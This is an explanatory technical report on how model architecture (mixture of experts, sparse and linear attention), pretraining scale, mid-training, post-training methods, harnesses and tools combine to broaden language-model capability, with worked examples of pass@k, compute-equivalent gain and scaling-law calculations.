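# How architecture, training, human feedback, multimodal input and tools combine to broaden AI capability

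## What is combined and what counts as broader capability

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents run on these models. Developers have widened what such systems can do by changing the network, changing how they train it, training it further on people's judgements of its answers, letting it take in images and sound as well as text, and connecting it to outside tools such as a search engine or a calculator. A finished product often combines all of these methods, which makes it hard to tell what each one contributed, and harder still to tell whether together they give more than they would separately.

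Text is split into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In a model that also handles pictures or audio, a token can be a patch of an image or a slice of sound. To produce an answer, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Because the draw is random, the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next.

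Training sets the network's parameters (or weights), the numbers that determine what it computes. Large models have billions of them. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to set them, measured in floating-point operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per training token, so a model with 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens of training text takes about 10^24 operations.

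Models can also write out their working before they answer, which is called chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered straight away proposed a sugar cube and then gave a strained justification. A model with a chain of thought listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and chose the coffee bean. One riddle is weak evidence, but the mechanism is simple. The network runs again for every extra token, and each run can build on what the earlier runs wrote.

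### The stages of building a system

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) published the data and intermediate versions for every stage. The figures here are for the 32-billion-parameter model.

Developers first choose the architecture, which sets how many layers the network has, how wide they are, and how information passes between tokens. Most leading models use some form of transformer, in which a mechanism called attention weighs how relevant the other tokens are to each token. Developers who want one network to handle text, images and sound often design for that at this stage, though they can also attach an image component to a finished text model.

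Next, in pretraining, the model processes a huge and varied corpus (5.5 trillion tokens for Olmo 3), and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language, facts and code, but it works by continuing text, so it may well follow a question with another question.

Mid-training continues the same next-token prediction on a smaller and better selected corpus. For Olmo 3 this meant 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, with some instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare for later training, and then another 100 billion tokens to accustom the model to long documents. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*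 (2025) notes that it still lacks a standard definition. Ettinger and colleagues count mid-training as part of building the base model, while Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a newsletter essay from someone who works on the Olmo models, counts it as post-training. The meaning of a claim such as "most of the improvement came from post-training" therefore depends on whether post-training includes mid-training.

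Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then choose the better of two answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Olmo 3 instead uses direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program's check instead of human preferences. The model attempts problems such as sums or coding tasks with tests, and training reinforces the attempts that pass.

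Pretraining Olmo 3, mid-training it and training it on long documents took about 47 days in total. Post-training took about 9 days, including repeated runs to find good settings.

At that point developers have a model, and they still have to build a system around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other components. The part that matters most for capability is the harness, the program that runs the model's tool calls, keeps track of its context and feeds results back to it. In practice, the stages don't follow a strict order, since developers return to earlier ones and many now run reinforcement learning with the tools already attached.

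### Three meanings of "more capable"

In the narrowest sense, broader capability means a higher score in one domain. OpenAI's Codex was a GPT model with further training on public Python code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that it solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. This is a large gain in programming, but it doesn't show whether Codex improved in other domains, such as translation or law.

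Breadth is useful performance in more domains. A system that improves from 5% to 15% on legal questions has not become broader in this sense, because it is still no use to someone with a legal problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes general-purpose AI from narrow AI by breadth, contrasting systems that perform a variety of tasks with systems built for a single one, such as playing chess.

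Generality is success on tasks that neither the training data nor the developers' preparation covered. It is easy to confuse with breadth, which a developer could achieve one field at a time by collecting examples and writing an automatic checker for each. A system prepared this way for fifty fields might still fail in the fifty-first. Outsiders need some knowledge of the training data to tell generality from breadth, but developers of leading models seldom publish its contents in full. This is a large part of why tests of generality are difficult to build.

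A model can improve in one domain without improving in related ones. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer encyclopedia questions with a search tool. They also tested it without the tool on 100 mathematics problems, a subject the training did not include. Given 64 attempts at each, the model solved 84 of the problems both before and after the training.

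### Do the gains compound or hit ceilings?

There are two rival claims about what happens when developers combine these routes. One is that the gains compound. On this view, a better base model gives reinforcement learning more to work with, reinforcement learning makes the model better at using tools, and tools bring in information that no training corpus holds, so the combined system can handle tasks nobody prepared it for. The other is that each gain is limited by something else. On this view, post-training can only bring out what the model learned in pretraining, reinforcement learning improves only what the reward measures, and a search engine helps only with questions that a search can answer.

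The ceiling claim has a respectable argument behind it. Interconnects compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which a team keeps one chassis and engine all year and finds most of its speed in adjustments. The essay's own case is a small Olmo model whose average on a set of evaluations rose from 35 to 48 through changes that left most of the pretraining alone. The word for this is elicitation: making a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. (The essay also holds that larger base models can absorb more varied changes, which is a point for compounding. The ceiling may exist and still move.)

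Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the argument measurable. They define the complexity of a task, at a given level of performance, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level. They then measure how much shorter the program gets when it can use a trained model, without counting the model's own length. The program includes everything that adapts the model: the script, any fine-tuning data and any altered weights. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so their figures are upper bounds from the best programs they found. They tested three open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and instruction following, and programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results on some of the tasks. Comparing versions of two of the models from different stages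 of training, they found that strong performance first became possible after pretraining, but often required programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same level, which is roughly what one would expect if post-training mostly elicits abilities the model already has.

A small addition can still add a real ability. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) studies harnesses that call one model many times and keep notes between calls. Its clearest example is finding out whether a route exists through a network of one-way links. The model only checks whether a single link exists, which is trivial, while the harness keeps a list of the places it has reached and works outwards. Together they solve the problem. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds, no transformer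 of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve it on every input by itself, even with a short chain of thought. The search procedure is perhaps a dozen lines of code, a tiny program by Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure.

The same pattern appeared in competition mathematics. A 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 43.6% inside a harness that made 85 calls per problem. When Gai and colleagues trained that model on transcripts from the harness and had it answer in one pass, it levelled off near 36%. A 4-billion-parameter model with the same training closed the gap, and a longer chain of thought did the same in a separate arithmetic experiment. The ceiling therefore applied to a particular model size and budget, and a simple loop around the model was enough to raise it.

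### Pass@k: telling elicitation from expansion

If training raises a model's accuracy from 30% to 60%, the model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. Accuracy alone does not show which happened, so researchers usually measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct.

Chen and colleagues gave the standard way to estimate it. Draw n answers to a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the correct ones, c. Then

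pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k answers that contain only wrong ones, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one right answer. For a whole benchmark, one averages over the problems.

Suppose a model gets a problem right in 2 of 64 samples. Pass@1 is 2/64, or about 3%. Pass@8 is 1 − C(62, 8)/C(64, 8) = 1 − (56 × 55)/(64 × 63) = 1 − 0.764, or about 24%. The simpler calculation 1 − (1 − 2/64)^8 gives 22%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

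| Correct in 64 samples | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 3% | 24% | 100% |
| 32 | 50% | 99.8% | 100% |

A model that goes from 2 correct samples out of 64 to 32 is much more likely to be right on a single attempt, but its pass@64 has not changed. This kind of improvement is called elicitation. A model that goes from 0 to 32 is a candidate for capability expansion, meaning that it now solves a problem it could not solve before within the stated number of attempts. Elicitation raises the left end of the pass@k curve without changing the right end, which rises only with expansion.

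Pass@k requires independent samples, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, and n should be comfortably larger than k for a stable estimate. The randomness setting also matters. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best setting for pass@100 was four times the best setting for pass@1, so a comparison at one fixed setting can favour either side. Using pass@k also means assuming that somebody can recognise the right answer once it appears. An improved version of Codex produced a correct program within 100 samples for 77.5% of problems, but when Chen and colleagues chose one sample per problem by the model's average token probability, without running the tests, that sample was correct for 44.5%.

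Failing any finite number of attempts, k, does not prove that a model cannot solve a problem. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 1%, it will fail all of 64 attempts a little more than half the time. At the usual 95% confidence, zero successes in 64 attempts is compatible with any success rate up to about 4.6%. Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. This definition is mathematically clean but awkward if taken literally, because a model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every possible text some probability, so it would eventually produce the answer to any problem. Claims about what a model can solve therefore need to state the number of attempts.

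Their own results show both the usefulness and the fragility of the measure. On 100 questions that need two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality, the base model solved 77 at least once in 64 attempts, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 81. With a single attempt, the base model did better, at 36.3% against 33.5%, so an ordinary accuracy score would have shown a small loss. Zhai and colleagues interpret the result as real expansion, though researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only elicits them. But the counts are small. Five questions became solvable and one stopped being solved. On the mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, three became solvable and three stopped being solved, which gives some idea of how much turnover to expect with no real change in ability.

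### Compute-equivalent gain

Pass@k compares versions of a model on one set of problems. It can't compare the gain from a calculator on arithmetic with the gain from better prompts on a history quiz. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain for such comparisons. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from a technique.

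In an invented example, a model trained with 10^23 operations scores 40% on a set of arithmetic word problems, and 55% with a calculator. Larger models from the same family need 4 × 10^23 training operations to reach 55% without a calculator, so the calculator's compute-equivalent gain is 4. The calculator doesn't change the model's score on a vocabulary test, so its gain there is 1.

The ratio therefore applies only to a particular benchmark, model family and scale, and should always be reported with them. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the training behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, improved instruction following as much as multiplying pretraining compute by more than 3,900. The equivalent factor was more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, and many more showed no gain. More pretraining compute tends to help on nearly all tasks,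 so a gain of 4 on one benchmark is worth less overall than four times the compute. For some tools the ratio has no finite value, because no amount of training compute will let a model without a search engine report yesterday's football results.

The unit makes the compounding claim testable. If the calculator gives a factor of 4 on the word problems and better prompting gives a factor of 3, independent gains would multiply to 12. A measured factor of 20 would mean that the two reinforce each other, while a factor of 5 would mean that their gains largely overlap. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results. They had no such measurements and left open how large the combined gains are.

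## Choosing the architecture

Changing the architecture once training has started usually means pretraining again. The leading open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) of 2025 and 2026 mostly keep the transformer's plan, in which a stack of similar layers alternates between moving information from token to token and processing each token by itself. The models differ mainly in how many of their parameters they use to process each token and how much of the earlier text each token can draw on.

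### How attention works and what it costs

Inside the network every token is a vector, a list of numbers. From it an attention layer computes three more vectors: a query, a key and a value. The key works roughly like a label, the value is the content that other tokens can pick up, and the layer matches a token's query against the labels of the tokens before it. For the token at position t, with vectors of length d, the layer first computes a score for each position s up to t, namely the product q_t·k_s divided by √d. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

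w_ts = exp(score_ts) / Σ_r exp(score_tr)

The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. If three tokens have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of about 79% and the others just under 11% each. A layer does this many times in parallel with different learned queries and keys. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 8,000 tokens has about 32 million pairs, and a text of 128,000 tokens has about 8.2 billion, which is about 256 times as many for 16 times the text. The feed-forward work grows only 16-fold, so attention comes to account for most of the computation as texts get longer.

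Attention also takes memory. While a model writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In a common configuration, each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, each with 128 numbers of two bytes, or 4,096 bytes. With 60 layers (an invented but plausible number), a million tokens would fill about 246 gigabytes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, treats the quadratic growth of attention's computation as the main obstacle to longer chains of thought and longer agent runs.

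### Mixture of experts

In a dense network, every token passes through all the feed-forward parameters. A mixture of experts replaces each large feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router. The router scores each expert from the token's vector, sends the token to the few highest-scoring experts, and combines their outputs in a weighted sum. Many designs add a shared expert that processes every token. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds this pattern in most large models of 2026.

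In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed formula assigns experts to each token, or word fragment, by its number in the vocabulary, so the same token goes to the same experts whatever the text is about. The word "expert" is therefore misleading, since it suggests a specialist in a field such as law or chemistry.

*Mistral Large 4*, the French company Mistral AI's documentation for its October 2026 model, describes a mixture of experts that accepts a million tokens of context. According to Gerke's *Large 4*, the model has one trillion parameters, about 49 billion of them active for any one token. The table compares it with other recent models. The figures for its predecessor come from Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), those for the open model K2-Horizon come from *K2-Horizon* (2026), and those for Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, come from codepointer's *How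 Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion | 23 billion | 6.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
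| Mistral Large 4 | about 1 trillion | about 49 billion | about 5% |

The saving in computation can be estimated by counting six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 10^25 operations by this estimate. A dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would have needed roughly 33 times as many.

The sparse model isn't necessarily as good as that dense one would have been. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier comparisons between the two designs and estimated that the sparse design improves training efficiency by at most 2×. In the *Kimi K3* model card, the model's developer, Moonshot AI, claims about 2.5× better scaling efficiency than Kimi K2 for its new architecture, which sends each token to 16 of 896 experts where K2 used 8 of 384.

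The extra parameters seem to help most with stored knowledge. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores lower than V4-Pro on knowledge tests, which DeepSeek attributes to its smaller size, but it gets comparable results on reasoning when allowed to write a longer chain of thought. Similarly, K2-Horizon, with only 23 billion active parameters, comes first or second among open-weight models on most of its developers' agentic and coding tests, but it is well behind the best models on expert-level science and the accuracy of factual recall. These models also differ in their data and training, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

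However, mixture-of-experts models are hard to run efficiently. All the experts must be held in memory even though each token uses only a few, so developers spread them over many machines. Each mixture-of-experts layer then has to send tokens to their experts and collect the results. DeepSeek got speedups of 1.5 to 1.73× on ordinary workloads by overlapping this communication with computation. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, some machines are overloaded while other experts get too little training. DeepSeek counters this by adjusting the routing scores and adding a small penalty for extreme imbalance within a single text.

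### Attending to less of the text

Sparse attention reduces the quadratic computation of attention by letting each token draw on only a selection of the earlier text. DeepSeek-V4 interleaves two kinds of attention layer that do this differently.

The first kind of layer uses learned weights to blend the keys and values around each block of m tokens into a single compressed entry. A small component called the indexer then scores every compressed entry for its relevance to the current token, using low-precision arithmetic to save compute. Ordinary attention runs only over the k highest-scoring entries and a window of the most recent tokens in uncompressed form. Without the window, a token would miss its nearest neighbours, because it can only use blocks that come entirely before its own. The second kind of layer compresses much more heavily and then attends to all the resulting entries.

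*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 41 layers with access to the whole text. Of these, 21 select 512 entries and 20 read a cache compressed 128 to 1. At a million tokens, each of those 20 layers reads about 7,800 entries.

DeepSeek estimates that, at a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per generated token and 10% of the KV cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%. The cache is about 2% of the size it would be in the common configuration described above, or about 5 gigabytes instead of 246 in the invented example. Some of this reduction comes from storing numbers less precisely. The indexer still has to score every compressed entry for every new token, so computation still grows quadratically, but the quadratic part is far smaller than before.

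An entry that misses the top 512 contributes nothing to that layer at that step, and blending 128 tokens into one entry may well blur an exact detail such as an invoice number. Other layers may make up for these losses. DeepSeek reports strong results for V4-Pro at a million tokens, including better scores than Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic long-context tests, but these are the company's own evaluations.

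### Layers with a fixed memory

A more radical saving is to stop keeping the earlier text. A recurrent layer reads tokens in order and carries a state of fixed size from one to the next. This is how the LSTM (long short-term memory) worked, which was the standard language network before the transformer appeared in 2017. Current models use a simpler kind of recurrent layer, linear attention, which is much easier to train in parallel.

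In one widely used version, the gated delta rule, the state is a matrix S. With a key k_t of length 1 and a value v_t, the update is

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

The factor α_t, between 0 and 1, fades old content. The bracket removes some of what the matrix holds under the key k_t, and the last term writes the new value there, with β_t setting the strength of the change. To read from the memory, the layer multiplies S by a query. Each token takes the same work wherever it stands in the text, so going from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens takes 16 times as much work instead of 256 times.

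The drawback is limited capacity. A 128 × 128 matrix can hold at most 128 values with fully independent keys, and beyond that the entries interfere with each other. Full attention has no such limit, because it keeps every key and value.

Developers therefore mix the two. *Kimi Linear*, a technical report from Moonshot AI, introduced Kimi Delta Attention, which refines the fading factor so that different parts of the memory can fade at different rates. The report claims that the resulting hybrid is the first to beat full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) summarises those experiments as showing that three linear layers per full-attention layer worked best at equal compute, with a one-to-one ratio close behind. The exact ratio apparently matters less than including both kinds of layer.

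Moonshot AI then used the design in a full-size model. According to SemiAnalysis, Kimi K3 has full attention at every fourth layer up to the 92nd and again at the 93rd, with Kimi Delta Attention elsewhere. Only the full-attention layers need a cache that grows with the text. DeepSeek compressed the attention in its layers instead of replacing most of it with a recurrent memory. Two of the leading open-weight developers have therefore chosen different designs, and no independent comparison at that size shows which is better.

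### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Attention processes all the positions of a text at once, so transformers train quickly on parallel hardware. But this also limits how many steps can build on one another in a single pass. That number depends on the number of layers, however long the input is, whereas an LSTM adds a step with every token.

In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that in one pass, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if it has a fixed number of layers and its numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates.

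For example, if five cups in a row are rearranged by a long list of swaps, working out where each cup ends up is easy with one step per swap. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that this problem lies outside TC⁰. If they are right, any given transformer that answers in one pass will fail on some lists once the lists are long enough. The same reasoning applies to the route-finding problem that Gai and colleagues solved with a simple harness.

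A chain of thought relaxes the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that the gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length n. About log n steps add little. A number of steps proportional to n is enough to track the cups, since the model can write down the new arrangement after each swap. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in n, then under some technical assumptions the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

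Looped transformers instead get the extra steps by running the text through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything. The number of loops needed for the cups grows only with log n. In practice, looping has been less impressive, and it saves more memory than computation. *Does the Mixer Matter?* cites an experiment in which looped models predicted text better than ordinary models with the same number of parameters, but closed only about 34–50% of the gap to ordinary models with the same compute.

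These theorems cover the worst case over inputs of unlimited length. A network with dozens of layers may handle every list of swaps it is given in practice. Even if suitable parameters provably exist, training may not find them. The lesson for system builders is fairly modest. When a task needs many dependent steps, the model needs room to write them out or a tool that carries them out.

### How much the architecture has mattered

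Reports on new models rarely show what the architecture contributed, because developers change so much at once. Between V3.2 and V4, DeepSeek changed the attention layers, the connections between layers and the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. To separate the contributions, researchers need either statistical analysis of many models or controlled experiments.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated progress statistically, using 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with published results on standard texts. They measured performance by loss, where lower is better. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They fitted a formula in which loss falls as parameters and training data grow, and in which both count for more in later models. They found that the compute needed to reach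 a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months). Gundlach and colleagues quote the total reduction as a factor of about 22,000. Even so, Ho and colleagues concluded that growth in compute had contributed more than better algorithms.

Their main formula assumes that a better algorithm saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. They also tried versions without this assumption, which fitted the historical data almost as well, so the data couldn't show whether the assumption is true.

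Gundlach and colleagues tested it by training their own models. They started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer choice compared with older one | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the function inside feed-forward layers | 1.17× |
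| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of token positions | 1.44× |
| Rescaling the numbers before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm as the method of rescaling | 1.09× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent for adjusting parameters | 1.67× |
| Different schedules for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05× |

No single component gave a 2× gain, and the gains overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together, they measured a difference of 1.33×, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted 3.55×. From an LSTM to the modern transformer, the measured gain was 7.9× and the predicted gain 21.7×. Davidson and colleagues had left open how large combined gains are. In these results, at least for parts of a small network, they are well below the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that modern components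 suit each other, so an old component does more damage in a modern network than it did in the network it came from. The exact sizes are uncertain, because individual training runs give 2.7× and 5.9× for the two measured gains instead of the 1.33× and 7.9× from fitted curves, though both are still below the predictions.

They then trained whole families of models, transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted the loss as a function of training compute C:

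loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

Here 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for one with the four older components, and 0.067 for the LSTM. The newer components hardly changed the exponent, but switching from the LSTM to a transformer raised it a lot. With these exponents, an LSTM needs about 24 times as much compute to get the improvement that a transformer gets from ten times as much. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a loss 3.4 above the unavoidable level, and 29 times to reach 2.5 above it.

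Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their headline numbers from runs of up to about 10^17 operations to a budget of 1.3 × 10^22, which is more than 100,000 times larger and typical of a notable model in 2023. At that budget, they estimate a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM. This is the product of 352× from the change from LSTM to early transformer, 3.7× from a better balance between parameters and data, and 2.6× from everything else, including an assumed 2× for mixture of experts. On a logarithmic scale, the first two gains, which grow with compute, make up 88% of the total. The 22,000× from Ho and colleagues is 6.5 times higher, and better data or other untested improvements might explain the gap.

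The 3,360× total is best treated as a rough guess. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×, even when the curves must match the experiments at 10^16 operations. Without that constraint, it ranges from 17× to 2.16 million×. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that the LSTM may have had too little tuning. The small individual gains, the overlap and the widening lead over the LSTM do not depend on the extrapolation, but they all come from tiny models trained on sequences of 128 tokens.

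If the slopes do hold at larger scales, estimates of steady algorithmic progress depend on the baseline architecture and the amount of compute. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models would improve by about 63% a year measured against LSTMs, but their advantage over dense transformers would stay at 2×. At 10^16 operations, the total gain over 2012–2023 would be only about 20×. Developers with large budgets have benefited much more from the transformer than those with small ones.

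### Breadth, and the signs of a poor choice

A more efficient architecture acts like extra pretraining compute, so it tends to help with nearly everything the training text covers. Attention that needs less compute over long texts also makes some tasks possible, such as working through a large codebase or a whole case file. Since attention works on any sequence of vectors, the same network can also process images and sound, sometimes with separate experts for them. Architecture doesn't give the model skills by itself, but it determines how much the model can learn from a given amount of compute and how much material it can take in at once.

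Some poor architecture choices become apparent only during training. In most networks, a residual connection carries each layer's input past the layer and adds it to the output, which keeps information flowing through a deep stack. DeepSeek tried a version with several parallel streams that mix at every layer, but training often became numerically unstable when it stacked many of these layers. If each of 60 layers amplifies the signal by 10%, the signal grows about 300-fold. DeepSeek fixed this by requiring the entries of each mixing matrix to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to 1, so the mixing can't amplify the signal.

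Comparing designs at one small size can also lead to the wrong choice for full size if their scaling exponents differ, as they did between the LSTM and the transformer. Training several sizes of each design and comparing the exponents is safer, though it takes more compute.

Poor recall over long contexts is harder to notice because it barely affects average loss. Most tokens are predictable from the nearby text, so a model can lose track of everything 100,000 tokens back and still have a low average loss. An advertised context length is only the amount of text a model accepts, so recall has to be tested separately. A direct test is to place facts at different depths in texts of increasing length, then ask the model for them. The test should include many facts at once, and passages that resemble the right one without containing the answer. In a hybrid with too little full attention, accuracy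 should fall as the number of facts grows, because the fixed memory fills up. In a model with sparse attention, it should fall when many similar passages compete for the selected entries. The best comparison is a full-attention model trained on the same data, since weak recall can also come from too little training on long documents.

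## Pretraining and mid-training

After choosing an architecture, developers train the model on one task, predicting the next token. Training lowers the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token. For example, raising p from 10% to 50% cuts the loss on that token from 2.30 to 0.69.

### Why one task teaches many skills

Predicting the next token in a varied corpus involves many other tasks. Predicting what follows an English sentence and the words "in French" takes some ability to translate. Predicting what follows "17 × 6 =" takes arithmetic, and finishing a half-written Python function takes some grasp of what the function is for. Nobody has to label these tasks or write a checker for them, whereas post-training needs example answers, human judgements or a checker, so it covers far fewer kinds of task. This is the main reason pretraining determines most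 of a model's breadth.

Pretraining also affects how much later stages can achieve. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with lower loss after pretraining solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed a similar pattern.

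However, a skill that is rarely needed has little effect on the average loss. Suppose a skill raises p from a third to almost 1, but on only one token in a million. Learning it lowers the average loss by about 0.000001, so training does little to encourage it.

Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, may have found a case of this. He trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of good web text. One test listed the birth years of three people, then identified three others only as born in the same year as someone in the first group. The question was when one of the second group was born. Guessing among the three years scores 33%. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, while the other models stayed within 5 points of guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the transformers' advantage.

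### How large a model, and how much text

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Two of the six operations are the multiplication and addition for each parameter when the model makes a prediction, and the other four compute the adjustments to the parameters.

A fixed budget can pay for a large model and little text or a small model and a lot of text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for the loss to more than 400 training runs:

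L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other two terms shrink as the model and the corpus grow. The two fitted exponents are nearly equal. When they are equal, the lowest loss for any compute budget is at D/N = (B/A)^(1/α). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that B ≈ 2.85A and α ≈ 0.35 reproduce the well-known ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, since 2.85^(1/0.35) ≈ 20. With D = 20N, the compute rule becomes C = 120N². A budget of 10^24 operations then gives N = √(10^24/120), or about 91 billion parameters, and D of about 1.8 trillion tokens.

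Most large models before 2022 had trained on roughly 300 billion tokens regardless of size, according to *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026). DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed a larger model trained with about the same compute. Later analysis of the Chinchilla scaling fit put the optimal ratio closer to 25 tokens per parameter, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025).

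Developers now go far beyond either figure. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected 257 base models and found that dense models with 10 to 100 billion parameters were trained on a median of about 210 tokens per parameter. The median was 1,040 for dense models with 1 to 10 billion parameters and 6,800 for those with fewer than 1 billion. For mixture-of-experts models, it was 1,640 tokens per active parameter.

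The 2022 ratio minimises loss for a given training budget but does not account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model also took about 10^24 operations to train, but used 172 tokens per parameter. If the formula and values above apply to it, its loss above the unavoidable minimum is only about 6% higher than that of the 91-billion-parameter model, while each token it generates takes roughly a third of the compute. The case for a small model is stronger when a system generates many answers to each question, as *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues.

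### What goes into the corpus

Developers choose the proportions of web text, code, mathematics and other material (including images, if the model will handle them) largely by training small models on different mixtures and extrapolating. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) did this for the split between general and specialised training. Curves fitted to models of 100 million to 1.3 billion parameters closely predicted the best split at 2.7 billion, though large developers have to extrapolate much further.

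Filtering removes pages that a classifier or a set of rules scores as poor. To make synthetic data, a language model often rewords real pages or turns them into questions and answers. This is meant to keep the model being trained from tying a fact so closely to one wording that it fails to retrieve the fact when a question is worded differently.

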